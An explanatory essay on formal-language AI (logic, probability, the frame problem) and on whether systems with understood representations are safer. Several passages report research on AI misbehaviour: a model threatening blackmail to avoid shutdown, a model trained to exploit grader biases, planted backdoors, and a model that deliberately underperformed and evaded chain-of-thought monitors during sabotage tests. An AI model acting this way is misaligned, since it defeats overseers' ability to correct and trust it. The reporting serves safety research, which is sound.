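# Building AI on formal languages with understood meanings

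## What does it mean to know what an AI's representations mean?

A formal language has exact rules for which expressions it allows and what each one means. Examples include arithmetic, programming languages, and the logics in which mathematicians write proofs. Some researchers propose that AI systems should store their knowledge and goals in formal languages, so that people could tell from the expressions what information a system uses and what its goals are. Most of today's leading systems are instead large neural networks, which store what they learn across billions of numbers set by a training process.

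Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and now the best-known advocate of building AI on formal languages, traced the idea to the early days of the field, before the systems it now competes with. His paper *Unifying Logic and Probability* (2015) describes a program that applies a general reasoning procedure to explicitly written knowledge as perhaps AI's most enduring idea. Engineers took a while to separate the procedure from the knowledge. MYCIN, an early program for reasoning about bacterial infections, ran on a large set of procedural rules and had no separate record of background facts such as the taxonomy of the organisms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, later designers gave the knowledge its own component, which made the programs easier to change and proved essential for explaining their conclusions. Deep learning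 has since changed how most researchers work. In written testimony published as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), Russell told senators that researchers had spent decades breaking intelligence into parts and working out each part mathematically, but now mostly train one enormous circuit from end to end.

### Worlds, truth and entailment

A formal language has a syntax, the rules for which strings of symbols count as sentences, and a semantics, the rule that gives each sentence a meaning. The standard way to give meanings goes back to the logician Alfred Tarski, and McDermott (1978), in *Tarskian Semantics, or No Notation Without Denotation!*, urged AI researchers to use it. This method specifies what the primitive symbols stand for, then gives precise rules that determine the meaning of every longer expression built from them. The meaning of a sentence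 is given by the conditions under which it is true.

A small example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl has three primitive statements about a house: *burglary*, *earthquake* and *alarm*. Each is a sentence, and we can form more sentences from them using "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". The syntax allows "if burglary then alarm" but not "burglary then if".

A possible world is one complete way things could be, detailed enough to settle every sentence in the language. Here there are three basic statements, each either true or false, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 worlds. The semantics specifies the worlds in which each sentence is true. "Burglary and alarm" is true in two of the eight, and "burglary or earthquake" in six. "If burglary then alarm" is false only in the two worlds with a burglary and no alarm, so it is true in the other six.

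Suppose the owner of the house accepts that last sentence as a rule, which eliminates two worlds. If she also learns that the alarm is silent, that eliminates four more, and there is no burglary in either of the two that remain. The rule and the sentence "The alarm is silent" together *entail* that there is no burglary. One sentence, or set of sentences, entails another when the second is true in every world in which the first is true. In the notation of Russell's 2015 article, T(α) is the set of worlds where α is true, and α entails β when T(α) ⊆ T(β), meaning that every world in the first set is also in the second.

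An earthquake happens in only one of the two remaining worlds, so we can't conclude whether there was one. A ringing alarm wouldn't have entailed a burglary either, because four worlds fit the rule and a ringing alarm, and in two of them nobody has broken in.

Entailment is a relation between sentences that holds or fails whether or not anyone has written a program to look for it. Programmers can therefore use it as a standard for checking their work. A reasoning program is sound if it only draws conclusions that its premises entail.

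### Putting numbers on the worlds

Owners of alarms rarely have certainties. Probability fits the same picture with one addition, a number for each world. The numbers cannot be negative and they must add up to 1. The probability of a sentence α is then the sum over the worlds where it is true:

P(α) = Σ P(ω), over all worlds ω in which α is true.

The figures below are invented to keep the sums easy. They respect the rule, since the two worlds it excludes get zero.

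| Burglary | Earthquake | Alarm | Fits the rule? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | yes | 0.01 |
| true | true | false | no | 0 |
| true | false | true | yes | 0.09 |
| true | false | false | no | 0 |
| false | true | true | yes | 0.03 |
| false | true | false | yes | 0.06 |
| false | false | true | yes | 0.02 |
| false | false | false | yes | 0.79 |

The alarm rings in four worlds with non-zero probability, which sum to 0.15. A burglary has probability 0.10, all of it in worlds where the alarm rings, so once the alarm has rung, the chance of a burglary is 0.10 / 0.15, or two in three. If the owner then hears on the radio that there was an earthquake, only two ringing worlds remain, one with a burglary (0.01) and one without (0.03), and the chance of a burglary drops to one in four. This drop follows from the table, without anyone having to write a separate rule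 for it. If the alarm is silent, the chance of a burglary is 0 / 0.85 = 0, which agrees with the logical result.

The number of worlds doubles with every added statement, so such tables soon become too large to write out in full. Bayesian networks are one compact way to write them. When there are infinitely many worlds, as when a variable can be any real number, we have to assign probabilities to sets of worlds. As David Poole and Alan Mackworth explain in their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, each single value can have probability zero even though a range of values does not. A sentence still gets the probability of the set of worlds where it is true.

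### The contrast with a neural network

A neural network is every bit as exact as the table. Each unit takes numbers x₁ … xₙ from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and applies a fixed function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

The result a is the unit's activation, which a person could compute by hand with patience. The network's inputs and outputs usually have agreed meanings too. In a language model, for example, the inputs encode text and the outputs are probabilities for the next piece of text.

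The table and the network differ in what lies between input and output. If the sixth number in the table rises from 0.06 to 0.07 and the last row falls by 0.01, anyone can say that silent earthquakes have become slightly more probable and quiet days slightly less. If a weight in the middle of a network rises by the same amount, the arithmetic changes in a definite way, but no rule connects the new number to any set of possible worlds. Such a network is called a *black box* because people can observe its inputs and outputs, but its internal states have no known meaning. As Russell told the senators, people can look inside but for the most part cannot make sense of what they find.

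Representations can have meanings even if no rule specifies them, and researchers have found some of these meanings by experiment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) reviews several such results. In the best known, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on moves from the board game Othello. They found that its activations encoded the state of the board and that the network used this encoding to predict legal moves.

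This evidence does not provide a general way to interpret the rest of a network's representations. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) proposes that a network has a world model when part of its workings mirrors the structure of the process that produced its data. The paper concedes that it is surprisingly hard to find a definition that is not trivially true, and it does not assume that a perfectly accurate network must have a world model. Interpretations can also mislead. Some researchers study a more interpretable network in place of the original, but *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that these replacements are fragile enough for an adversary to exploit.

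*AI and World Models* (2026) goes further and claims that nobody can make or validate a tractable theory of how a large neural net works. The Othello result is a reason to doubt such a general claim, since it is a partial theory that passed a test. A weaker claim is enough here. The definition of a formal language specifies what its expressions mean, but researchers have to work out what a network's representations mean empirically, piece by piece, and their findings are open to revision.

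### Three things "we understand it" can mean

People who call a system "understood" may mean any of three things, and the meaning often changes within arguments about formal languages.

People who say they know what an AI's representations mean may be claiming to *know the semantics*, which a formal language provides. This means that, given any expression in the system, they can work out in which worlds it is true, or how probable it makes each world.

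They may mean that they *know what the symbols refer to*. The semantics of the alarm example would be exactly the same if its three statements were named p, q and r. The designer supplies the connection between *burglary* and burglars. In the procedure Poole and Mackworth describe, she chooses a part of the world to describe, decides what each symbol will mean, writes down sentences that are true under those meanings, and then asks questions. The computer receives nothing until the third step, when it receives the sentences without their meanings. If an installer connects the *alarm* symbol to the smoke detector, every entailment remains valid, but the conclusions about burglars become worthless. Philosophers call the connection between symbol and thing grounding. Galton (1988), in *Formal Semantics*, made a related distinction between what an expression means in a language and what a person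 means by using it, and held that formal semantics captures only the former.

The gap now matters in practice because language models can write formal descriptions of a situation on request. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) separates two tests of such a description: whether it runs and is internally consistent, and whether it is faithful to the situation. A description that runs and is consistent could still be unfaithful. Faithfulness is also harder to score, because several formalizations of the same situation may be reasonable.

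Finally, people may mean that they can *predict what the system will do*. Knowing the semantics helps, but may not be enough. For example, one short program takes a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Every line is easy to understand, but mathematicians spent decades trying and failing to prove that the program stops for every starting number. AI systems have a more ordinary version of this problem. Russell's 2015 article reports that computing exact probabilities is usually infeasible for the large models people want to use. The programs approximate by random sampling, so their answers may differ somewhat from the correct ones defined by the language.

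People can also predict an AI system's behavior from its track record, without knowing what its representations mean. This is how people trust most neural networks, and it can fail abruptly. Russell's group found that an average human player could beat Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human by using a legal but unusual style of play that would not have troubled a human opponent.

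So knowing the semantics is not enough to know what the symbols refer to or how the system will behave. The argument for formal languages must be that knowing the semantics makes both easier to find out.

### The parts of a system, and two versions of the proposal

A *knowledge base* is the set of sentences or program statements that a system stores as its explicit knowledge. The rule about burglaries and alarms is a knowledge base with one entry. *Inference* is computing conclusions, or updated probabilities, from a knowledge base and some observations.

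A *world model* is the part of a system that represents how the world is and how it changes when the system acts. It need not be formal. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) points out that even with an accurate world model, errors in observation, memory or execution can lead to unsafe decisions.

A *specification* is a formal statement of what a system must or must not bring about. In *Using Formal Languages*, McIlraith (2024) gives the example of a care robot that must make sure the bath is between 38 and 43 degrees Celsius immediately before it lets anyone in. A specification like this one separates acceptable outcomes from unacceptable ones. A *utility function*, which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes, also ranks the outcomes within each group.

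The strong form of the proposal is to build the whole AI out of parts with defined meanings. Russell calls this "well-founded" AI. In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, he explained the term as rigorous understanding of how a system works, what it knows, what it wants and what it will do, which covers much more than semantics. Slides by Russell (2023) start from a "rigorous, decomposable semantic substrate", for example a language for probabilistic programs, which are programs that make random choices and so define a probability for each possible world. He then wants to derive the whole agent's behaviour from its components and how they fit together, and to run everything on verified software. A project description in Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* presents the work as a bet on an alternative to deep learning.

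In its weak form, the proposal requires defined meanings only for the parts on which safety depends. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Russell, call for three such parts: a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that checks whether the AI, or a particular output of it, meets the specification according to the world model. The AI itself can be a neural network that no one understands. If the check succeeds, the guarantee still holds, but only as far as the world model is right, so Dalrymple and colleagues want humans to be able to inspect that model. *AI and World Models* is pessimistic about neural networks and therefore proposes a similar arrangement, enclosing them in a provably safe guardrail. It adds the demanding requirement that the world model cover human social life as well as physics, because many of AI's unforeseen consequences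 will be social.

Many designs fall between the two. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, searches a tree of possible moves. The rules that define the tree have an exact meaning, but neural networks choose which branches to explore and judge the positions. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss specifications whose top level is written in logic, while a trained network decides whether a concept such as "harm" applies.

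If systems built entirely from formal parts turn out to be much less capable than neural networks, that is a serious problem for the strong form and a smaller one for the weak form, which keeps the network. Doubts about whether the symbols refer to what their designers intended apply to both forms, since even the weak form's guarantee depends on a world model and a specification that a person or a machine had to write.

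## Why might understood representations make AI safer?

Researchers have made the safety argument for formal languages in pieces over several decades. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Testing cannot cover every situation that an AI system will meet.
2. People can query explicit knowledge, correct it and check it for consistency.
3. If a system consists of well-defined parts, people can derive properties of the whole from properties of the parts.
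4. Opaque systems allow none of this to the same degree.

Understood representations might make AI safer because people can find and fix more of a system's faults before those faults do harm. Such a system doesn't necessarily have fewer faults to begin with. A program with a clearly written but terrible goal is as dangerous as a neural network with the same goal, unless somebody reads the goal and stops the program.

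### Who made the argument

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, collected earlier statements of the argument in MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*. In one of them, from 1977, the philosopher Margaret Boden compared AI researchers to the sorcerer's apprentice, who knew enough magic to set the brooms to work but not enough to keep them from flooding the castle. She wanted programs to be "intelligible and explicit" so that people would stay in control of them.

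Galliers explained in 1988 that if a theory consists of logical axioms, people can find out whether its parts contradict each other or have consequences that nobody expected when the theory was in English. In ordinary computer code, by contrast, she wrote that the behavior of interacting agents is often a property of the entire program, and nobody can isolate the effect of one part. Whitby made a similar argument against neural networks in 1996, writing that people can test such software on many cases and know that it works, but will typically never know exactly how.

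Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in 2013 that an auditor may be able to discover why a decision tree or Bayesian network made a particular judgment, even when it has learned from data. This may be nearly impossible with a complicated neural network.

Muehlhauser described a "common view", which he did not call a consensus, that testing gives some confidence in any system, transparency makes further checks available, and logic-based systems are usually more transparent than statistical ones. He doubted parts of this view, asking whether the advantage survives as systems grow, how much of it is due to a good user interface, and whether the label "logic-based" or "Bayesian" predicts transparency at all. He noted that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept may be no easier to understand than a large neural network. Knowing the semantics, in the previous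 section's sense, helps an auditor little unless she also knows what the symbols refer to.

### Russell's version

Russell said in the interview with Schmidt Sciences that the point of well-founded AI is "absolute confidence" that it will keep acting in human interests. Besides defined semantics, derived behavior and verified software, his slides include a fourth element, which he calls a secure digital ecosystem in *Safe AI*. In it, computers would run only programs that carry proofs of their own safety. Something like this is needed because a well-understood design can't by itself stop careless developers from using a different one.

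Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, gave six reasons for expecting AI to return to representations with defined meanings, while deep learning would connect them to raw perception:

- deep learning often fails to generalize and needs far more data than a person does
- these failings may sink flagship projects such as self-driving cars
- people gain rigor, transparency and modularity when they can analyze a system as having knowledge and reasoning with it
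- circuits, including neural networks, are limited in the general knowledge they can express
- a learner needs prior knowledge to generalize well from a few examples
- people can improve a system by supplying knowledge instead of training data

Only the third reason is the safety argument. The others are mostly about what works, though poor generalization also matters for safety because a system that generalizes badly will fail in unfamiliar situations. Later successes of deep learning could therefore undermine most of Russell's forecast without weakening the safety argument. He also denied that the representations must be written by hand, and gave science as an example of well-defined knowledge that people learned from data.

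Speaking to safety researchers in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) objected to the phrase "making AI safe" because it suggests that AI systems arrive like an alien spaceship and researchers must then make them harmless. He imagined an aviation industry that had given up on machines and bred ever larger birds instead. When the regulator asked for proof that the birds would not eat the passengers, the breeders had none and lobbied to abolish the regulations.

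His demands have since stayed much the same. In October 2025 he signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. In an interview the following January, Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), he said that companies should have to prove that such systems are safe and benefit people, but admitted that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aircraft. In his 2024 talk, he had suggested avoiding this problem by requiring proof only that a system will not do certain plainly unacceptable things, such as copying itself without permission or breaking into other computers. Fortune (2026) reported that in New Delhi in February 2026 he remarked on how far companies and governments are from AI that is provably beneficial. According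 to a summary of a podcast from the same month, Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), he considers the current approach "fundamentally impoverished" and thinks that scaling has hidden its limits.

### Premise 1: testing cannot cover every situation

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use, and testers try it n times. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. So after 10,000 trials without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. If people then use the system ten million times a day, the test results are still compatible with almost 3,000 failures a day.

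Even this calculation assumes that the tests are a fair sample of later use, and often they aren't. An adversary can choose the inputs. Russell's slides cite Eykholt and colleagues, who altered a stop sign so that an image classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit. They also cite Goldwasser and colleagues, who showed that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor in it, so that it behaves well on all normal inputs but gives an answer the trainer chose on specially designed ones.

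A system may also behave differently because it is being tested. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, compare this possibility to Volkswagen's cars, which produced fewer emissions in official tests than on the road. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports experimental evidence of it in one of the company's own language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a staged scenario, the model worked as an email assistant and found material it could use to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never blackmailed the executive. But while it processed the emails, its activations contained patterns that the researchers had linked to the words "fake" and "fictional". When they switched off these and similar patterns, the model threatened blackmail in some runs.

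The first premise is therefore well supported, but it applies to formal systems too. Muehlhauser's survey quotes Fox, who warned in 1993 that formal techniques are only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate the conditions and hazards of use. Russell said in his 2024 talk that if researchers build AI to be safe by construction and do their job right, they won't have to do any testing. The people who write the specification would then have to anticipate more, because testing is one of the main ways designers discover what they missed.

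### Premise 2: people can query, correct and check explicit knowledge

Querying a knowledge base means asking what it entails, and checking its consistency means asking whether at least one possible world makes everything in it true. Suppose a knowledge base contains the rule "if burglary then alarm", and a neighbor adds the report "there was a burglary and the alarm was silent". Every world that fits the report breaks the rule, so a program can detect the contradiction before anyone relies on the result. Suppose the owner then learns that the burglar cut the wire, and changes the rule to "if burglary and the wire is intact, then alarm". She has edited one sentence, and the semantics determines exactly which conclusions change.

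However, consistency is a weak test. It detects sentences that cannot all be true, but misses a false sentence that doesn't contradict the others. For example, the absurd rule "if earthquake then burglary" is consistent with the original rule.

People can ask a language model in English how it reached an answer, but its explanation is another output and may have little to do with the computation it describes. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), which discusses Anthropic's research, cites an earlier finding that a model's account of how it added two numbers bore little relation to how it had computed the sum. A query to a knowledge base draws on the same sentences that the system uses to decide what to do, provided that its designers made those decisions depend on the knowledge base. If a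 separate neural network chooses the actions, the sentences may be no better a guide to the system's decisions than the model's account was to its arithmetic.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes a similar argument based on accountability. Her article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) discusses COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Rudin wrote that typing errors in its inputs seem to be common and sometimes affect bail decisions, yet defendants cannot check the calculation. She compared COMPAS with a short list of rules that a program had learned from data. The rules predict a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They were about as accurate as COMPAS, and a defendant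 can apply them by hand. Rudin suggested that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs as well.

A defendant who can see the rules can also dispute them, for instance by objecting that they treat young men differently from young women. This is a benefit even if the rules are no more accurate. But Rudin's example is easy to check partly because it is so short, and we can't tell from it how much accountability would remain in a knowledge base with a million entries.

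### Premise 3: people can derive properties of the whole from the parts

Take the care robot from the previous section, which must make sure that the bath is between 38 and 43 degrees before it lets anyone in. Suppose that its thermometer is never off by more than half a degree, and that its controller allows entry only when the reading is between 38.5 and 42.5. Write T for the true temperature and R for the reading. Then:

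|R − T| ≤ 0.5 and 38.5 ≤ R ≤ 42.5 together entail 38 ≤ T ≤ 43.

The two parts guarantee a safe bath only in combination, and the engineers can work this out without filling a bath. If they later fit a thermometer with an error of up to one degree, they can see at once that the guarantee is lost and that narrowing the controller's range to 39–42 would restore it.

This kind of derivation needs more than exact parts. The engineers could start from a fact relating the thermometer to temperature. The parts of a neural network are just as exact, but no single weight comes with a fact about temperature or harm from which to start.

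The bath also shows where such derivations break down. If hot water is still running in, the temperature may pass 43 degrees between the reading and the moment somebody steps in. The proof remains valid, but it covers only the water at the time of the reading. This illustrates Fox's point that most systems work in surroundings that nobody can monitor completely. Cost is another obstacle. Bowen and Hinchey reported in 1995 that only about a tenth of CICS, a project often cited as a major application of formal methods, had received formal treatment. The premise is easier to defend as a claim about selected parts and properties than as a claim about everything an agent will do, and the weak form of the proposal needs only the narrower claim.

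### Premise 4: opaque systems allow less of this

The alternative to building understood systems is to train a neural network and then try to interpret it. The leading AI companies have mostly chosen this approach. Delaney, Guest and Williams sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Nineteen were on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to translate a network's internal workings into human concepts, and two were on designs that would be safe from the start. They suggest that one reason for so few papers on safe designs is that such designs are unlikely to make current products more useful.

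Rudin objects to explaining black boxes after the fact because an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, and its users may not know where. If the explanation agreed with the model everywhere, it would be equivalent to the model, and people could use it instead. This objection applies to substitutes that imitate a model's outputs. It is weaker against methods that examine the network itself, which have improved considerably.

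In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, presented a method called the Jacobian lens. A language model holds a long list of numbers, a vector, for each position in a text. Each layer of the network updates the vector, and after the last layer a fixed matrix W converts it into scores for every possible next word or piece of a word. The researchers asked how a small change to the vector h at an intermediate layer ℓ would alter the final vectors, at that position and all later ones. They averaged the answer over positions and a thousand texts to get a matrix J for each layer. The readout is then

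lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h)),

where norm rescales the vector and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of the words that this internal state tends to make the model produce, sooner or later, across many contexts.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the words affect the computation. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has "spider" in the lens before it answers 8. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. They also examined a model that colleagues had trained with the hidden aim of exploiting supposed biases in the software that graded it. On ordinary questions, such as what 17 times 23 is, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words. Neither word appeared in a model without the hidden aim, and an older method found neither in the model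 that had it. Neel Nanda, who leads a similar team at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on a model whose weights are public.

These results count against Whitby's claim that people will typically never know exactly how a network works, at least for some of the network's steps. Researchers could read an intermediate step, change it and get the answer they expected, which is part of what knowledge bases would allow according to the second premise.

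The readouts researchers can get from a model are still far from a set of sentences. A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. A list of words is neither true nor false, so nobody can check whether two readouts contradict each other. Correcting a representation also doesn't always correct everything the model does with that information. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model processed a Spanish text, it named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but when asked to continue the text, it did so in fluent Spanish. In a knowledge base that records the language in a single sentence, the correction would apply to every conclusion that depends on that sentence.

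The patterns the lens picks out account for less than a tenth of the activity inside the model. Practiced skills, such as writing grammatically, mostly bypass them, and a harmful behavior might bypass them too if training had made it automatic. Partly for this reason, Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring these patterns would be enough to catch a dangerous plan.

Developers can also follow a model's reasoning by reading its chain of thought, the text it writes for itself while working on a problem. According to Gizmodo, a 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called this a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and the company's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain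 of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

Most of this evidence comes from tests in which people instructed the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and its other evaluations suggest that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Astra uses a looped design, in which activations pass through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more of its reasoning without producing text. Some outside experts worry more about future models, and Fortune (2026) reported fears that other companies will copy this design and extend it until people can no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

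Gurnee and colleagues showed that networks are less opaque than they used to be. OpenAI's report gives a reason not to assume that this trend will continue, because a new design or training method can remove a way of understanding networks that people relied on, even when the developer is trying to preserve it. The fourth premise therefore holds as a comparison between networks and formal languages, but not as a claim that networks must remain black boxes. Developers have to check whether their methods of reading networks still work on each new one, whereas the truth conditions of a sentence in a formal language stay the same however much the system around it changes.

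## How far does mathematical logic get?

Fixed truth conditions are useful only if the language can express the knowledge an AI system needs, and the language of the alarm example could express very little. Its three statements, one about a burglary, one about an alarm and a rule connecting them, covered a single house. A street of a thousand houses would require three thousand statements. Logicians call such a language propositional because its smallest units are whole statements with no internal parts. First-order logic, which Gottlob Frege and others developed from the 1870s onward, gives those statements parts. For AI's first few decades, it was the main candidate for the language in which machines would store knowledge.

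### Objects, relations, functions and quantifiers

A first-order language has names for objects, such as *Bill*, and symbols for relations between them, such as *Parent*. It also has symbols for functions, which map one object to another, as *Father* maps a person to their father. The simplest sentences apply a relation to some objects, as in Parent(Bill, William), or equate two objects, as in Father(William) = Bill. "Not", "and", "or" and "if … then" work as before.

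The important addition is the quantifiers, ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is"). With a variable h that ranges over houses, one sentence covers the whole street, however long it is:

∀h (Burglary(h) → Alarm(h)).

The order of quantifiers can change a formula's meaning. ∀h ∃k Opens(k, h) means that every house has some key that opens it, while ∃k ∀h Opens(k, h) means that a single key opens them all. The English sentence "a key opens every house" could mean either.

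A possible world now has to specify which objects exist, which object each name refers to, which objects stand in each relation, and what each function returns. Worlds can therefore differ in how many objects they contain. Russell's *Unifying Logic and Probability* illustrates this with the question of how many children Bill has, given the two facts Father(William) = Bill and Father(Junior) = Bill. In first-order logic we can conclude only that he has at least one, because William and Junior may be the same person and Bill may have other children the facts don't mention. A database would return two, because its semantics adds the assumptions that different names refer to different objects and that every object has a name.

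Russell uses the rules of chess to show how much quantifiers shorten a description. In *Unifying Logic and Probability*, he estimates that the rules take about one page in first-order logic, 10⁵ pages in propositional logic and 10³⁸ pages as a finite automaton, which lists every arrangement of the whole board as a separate state. (Some copies of the article give the first figure as "100 pages" because 10⁰ lost its superscript.) His slides for the article include a sample from each language. Propositional logic needs a separate symbol, such as WhiteKingOnC4@Move12, for every combination of piece, square and move. First-order logic uses a single relation, On, with places for the color, the piece, the two coordinates and the time.

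The propositional figure is easy to believe after trying one rule. In first-order logic, and leaving out color, the rule that two pieces never share a square is

∀p, q, x, y, t (On(p, x, y, t) ∧ On(q, x, y, t) → p = q).

In chess, two pieces can't be on the same square at once. In propositional logic, the obvious way to write this rule takes a separate sentence for each combination of a pair of pieces, a square and a move. With 32 pieces there are 496 pairs, so a game of 100 moves on 64 squares needs 496 × 64 × 100, or about 3.2 million sentences. At fifty sentences to a page, the rule fills more than 60,000 pages.

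Russell is interested in short theories mainly because they are easier to learn from data. Like Rudin's short list of rules, they are also easier to check. But the consequences of a short theory can still be hard to work out. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet no one knows whether White can force a win from the opening position.

### A derivation and what it explains

Suppose a hospital program has to decide whether a drug is safe for a patient. Its knowledge base contains one general rule and two facts:

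1. ∀p, d, c (Allergic(p, c) ∧ BelongsTo(d, c) → ¬Safe(d, p))
2. Allergic(Ann, penicillins)
3. BelongsTo(amoxicillin, penicillins)

The rule means that if a person p is allergic to a class of drugs c, and drug d belongs to that class, then d is not safe for p. The program derives three more lines:

4. Allergic(Ann, penicillins) ∧ BelongsTo(amoxicillin, penicillins) → ¬Safe(amoxicillin, Ann), from line 1, putting Ann for p, amoxicillin for d and penicillins for c
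5. Allergic(Ann, penicillins) ∧ BelongsTo(amoxicillin, penicillins), from lines 2 and 3
6. ¬Safe(amoxicillin, Ann), from lines 4 and 5

Anyone can read the list backwards to see why the program rejected amoxicillin. A doctor who doubts the answer can dispute only the first three lines, because the others follow from them by fixed rules.

Checking a derivation is also much easier than finding one. A short program can confirm that each line follows from earlier ones, so people don't have to trust the large and possibly faulty program that did the searching. Proof assistants for mathematicians rely on this separation of searching and checking. But the derivation provides no support for line 1, which is only as credible as the medical evidence behind it.

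### McCarthy's program

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wanted machines to make everyday decisions by derivations like this. He presented *Programs with Common Sense* at a conference in December 1958 and published it the following year. He later described it as probably the first paper on AI that uses logic to represent information in the computer's memory. It proposed an "advice taker", a program that people could improve by telling it things, without knowing much about how it worked. The advice taker would have common sense if it could deduce, by itself, a wide enough range of immediate consequences from what people told it and the information it already had.

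McCarthy's example was a man at his desk who wants to get to the airport. From premises such as "his car is at home" and "he can drive anywhere in the county", the program was supposed to deduce that he should walk to the car. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, called the idea half-baked. He doubted that sound deduction could lead to this conclusion, since a taxi might be cheaper, or the man could cancel his flight. He also pointed out that the example did not mention time. Both complaints were fair, and much of the later research in logical AI has been about how to handle change over time or exceptions.

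According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McCarthy held that writing a problem in logic helps researchers understand it, which they must do before they can implement a solution. He did not insist that finished AI systems work by proving theorems. The alternative was to let machines learn or evolve the right behavior, with the risk that the resulting representations would be too complex for people to understand. The scale of learning's success since then counts heavily against the claim that understanding has to come first, but the black-box problem shows that the risk of incomprehensible representations was real.

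McCarthy and Hayes (1969) addressed the problem of time in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, where a program had to prove that a strategy would reach its goal before carrying it out. Their language, the *situation calculus*, treats a complete state of the world at one moment as an object called a situation. A fluent is a fact that can change. Holds(f, s) means that fluent f is true in situation s, and Result(a, s) is the situation that follows when an agent performs action a in s.

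Imagine that the care robot from earlier sections needs a full bath and a closed bathroom door. It starts in situation s₀, and its plan is to fill the bath and then close the door. Its knowledge base describes the effects of the two actions:

∀s Holds(bathFull, Result(fill, s))

∀s Holds(doorClosed, Result(closeDoor, s)).

To prove that the plan works, the robot has to derive that both fluents hold in Result(closeDoor, Result(fill, s₀)).

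### What an action leaves unchanged

The derivation fails because nothing entails that the bath is still full, although the second sentence entails that the door is closed at the end. The premises are true in some possible worlds where closing the door empties the bath. Nobody wrote a sentence to exclude such a world because nobody would think of it. McCarthy and Hayes named this the *frame problem*: how to state what an action leaves unchanged without writing a sentence for every case.

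Writing those sentences works. The robot's designers can add that if the bath is full in s, it is also full in Result(closeDoor, s), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people have handled quite complex problems this way. But this approach requires too many sentences. With 100 actions and 500 fluents, there are 50,000 pairs, and in nearly all of them the action leaves the fluent unchanged. Each new action could require hundreds more sentences.

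In 1991 the logician Raymond Reiter published a more economical solution. He wrote one sentence for each fluent, called a successor-state axiom, which lists everything that can make the fluent true or false. For the bath it might be

∀a, s (Holds(bathFull, Result(a, s)) ↔ a = fill ∨ (Holds(bathFull, s) ∧ a ≠ drain)).

In words, the bath is full after an action exactly when the action was filling it, or when it was already full and the action was not draining it. When the robot fills the bath, the first condition is met. When the robot then closes the door, the bath stays full by the second condition, but the knowledge base must also state that closing the door is neither filling nor draining. The designers now need 500 axioms about change instead of up to 50,000. When they add an action, they edit only the axioms for the fluents it affects.

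The saving comes from "exactly when", which requires the designers to have listed every cause. A leaking plug can empty the bath without anyone draining it, but the axiom rules this out, so the robot could prove that the bath is full while the water was running out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* calls the narrow, technical problem "largely solved". Some philosophers have used the name for the much wider problem of how a reasoner knows what matters in a situation. For instance, $20 in a wallet in your pocket will probably still be there after you have been shopping, but $20 left on the store counter probably won't. The encyclopedia's article on logic and AI criticizes this wider reading for adding little to the technical work, but it also finds no systematic account of how to choose the fluents. Reiter's axioms don't help with that choice, which can cause a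 guarantee about an AI system to fail.

### Withdrawing a conclusion

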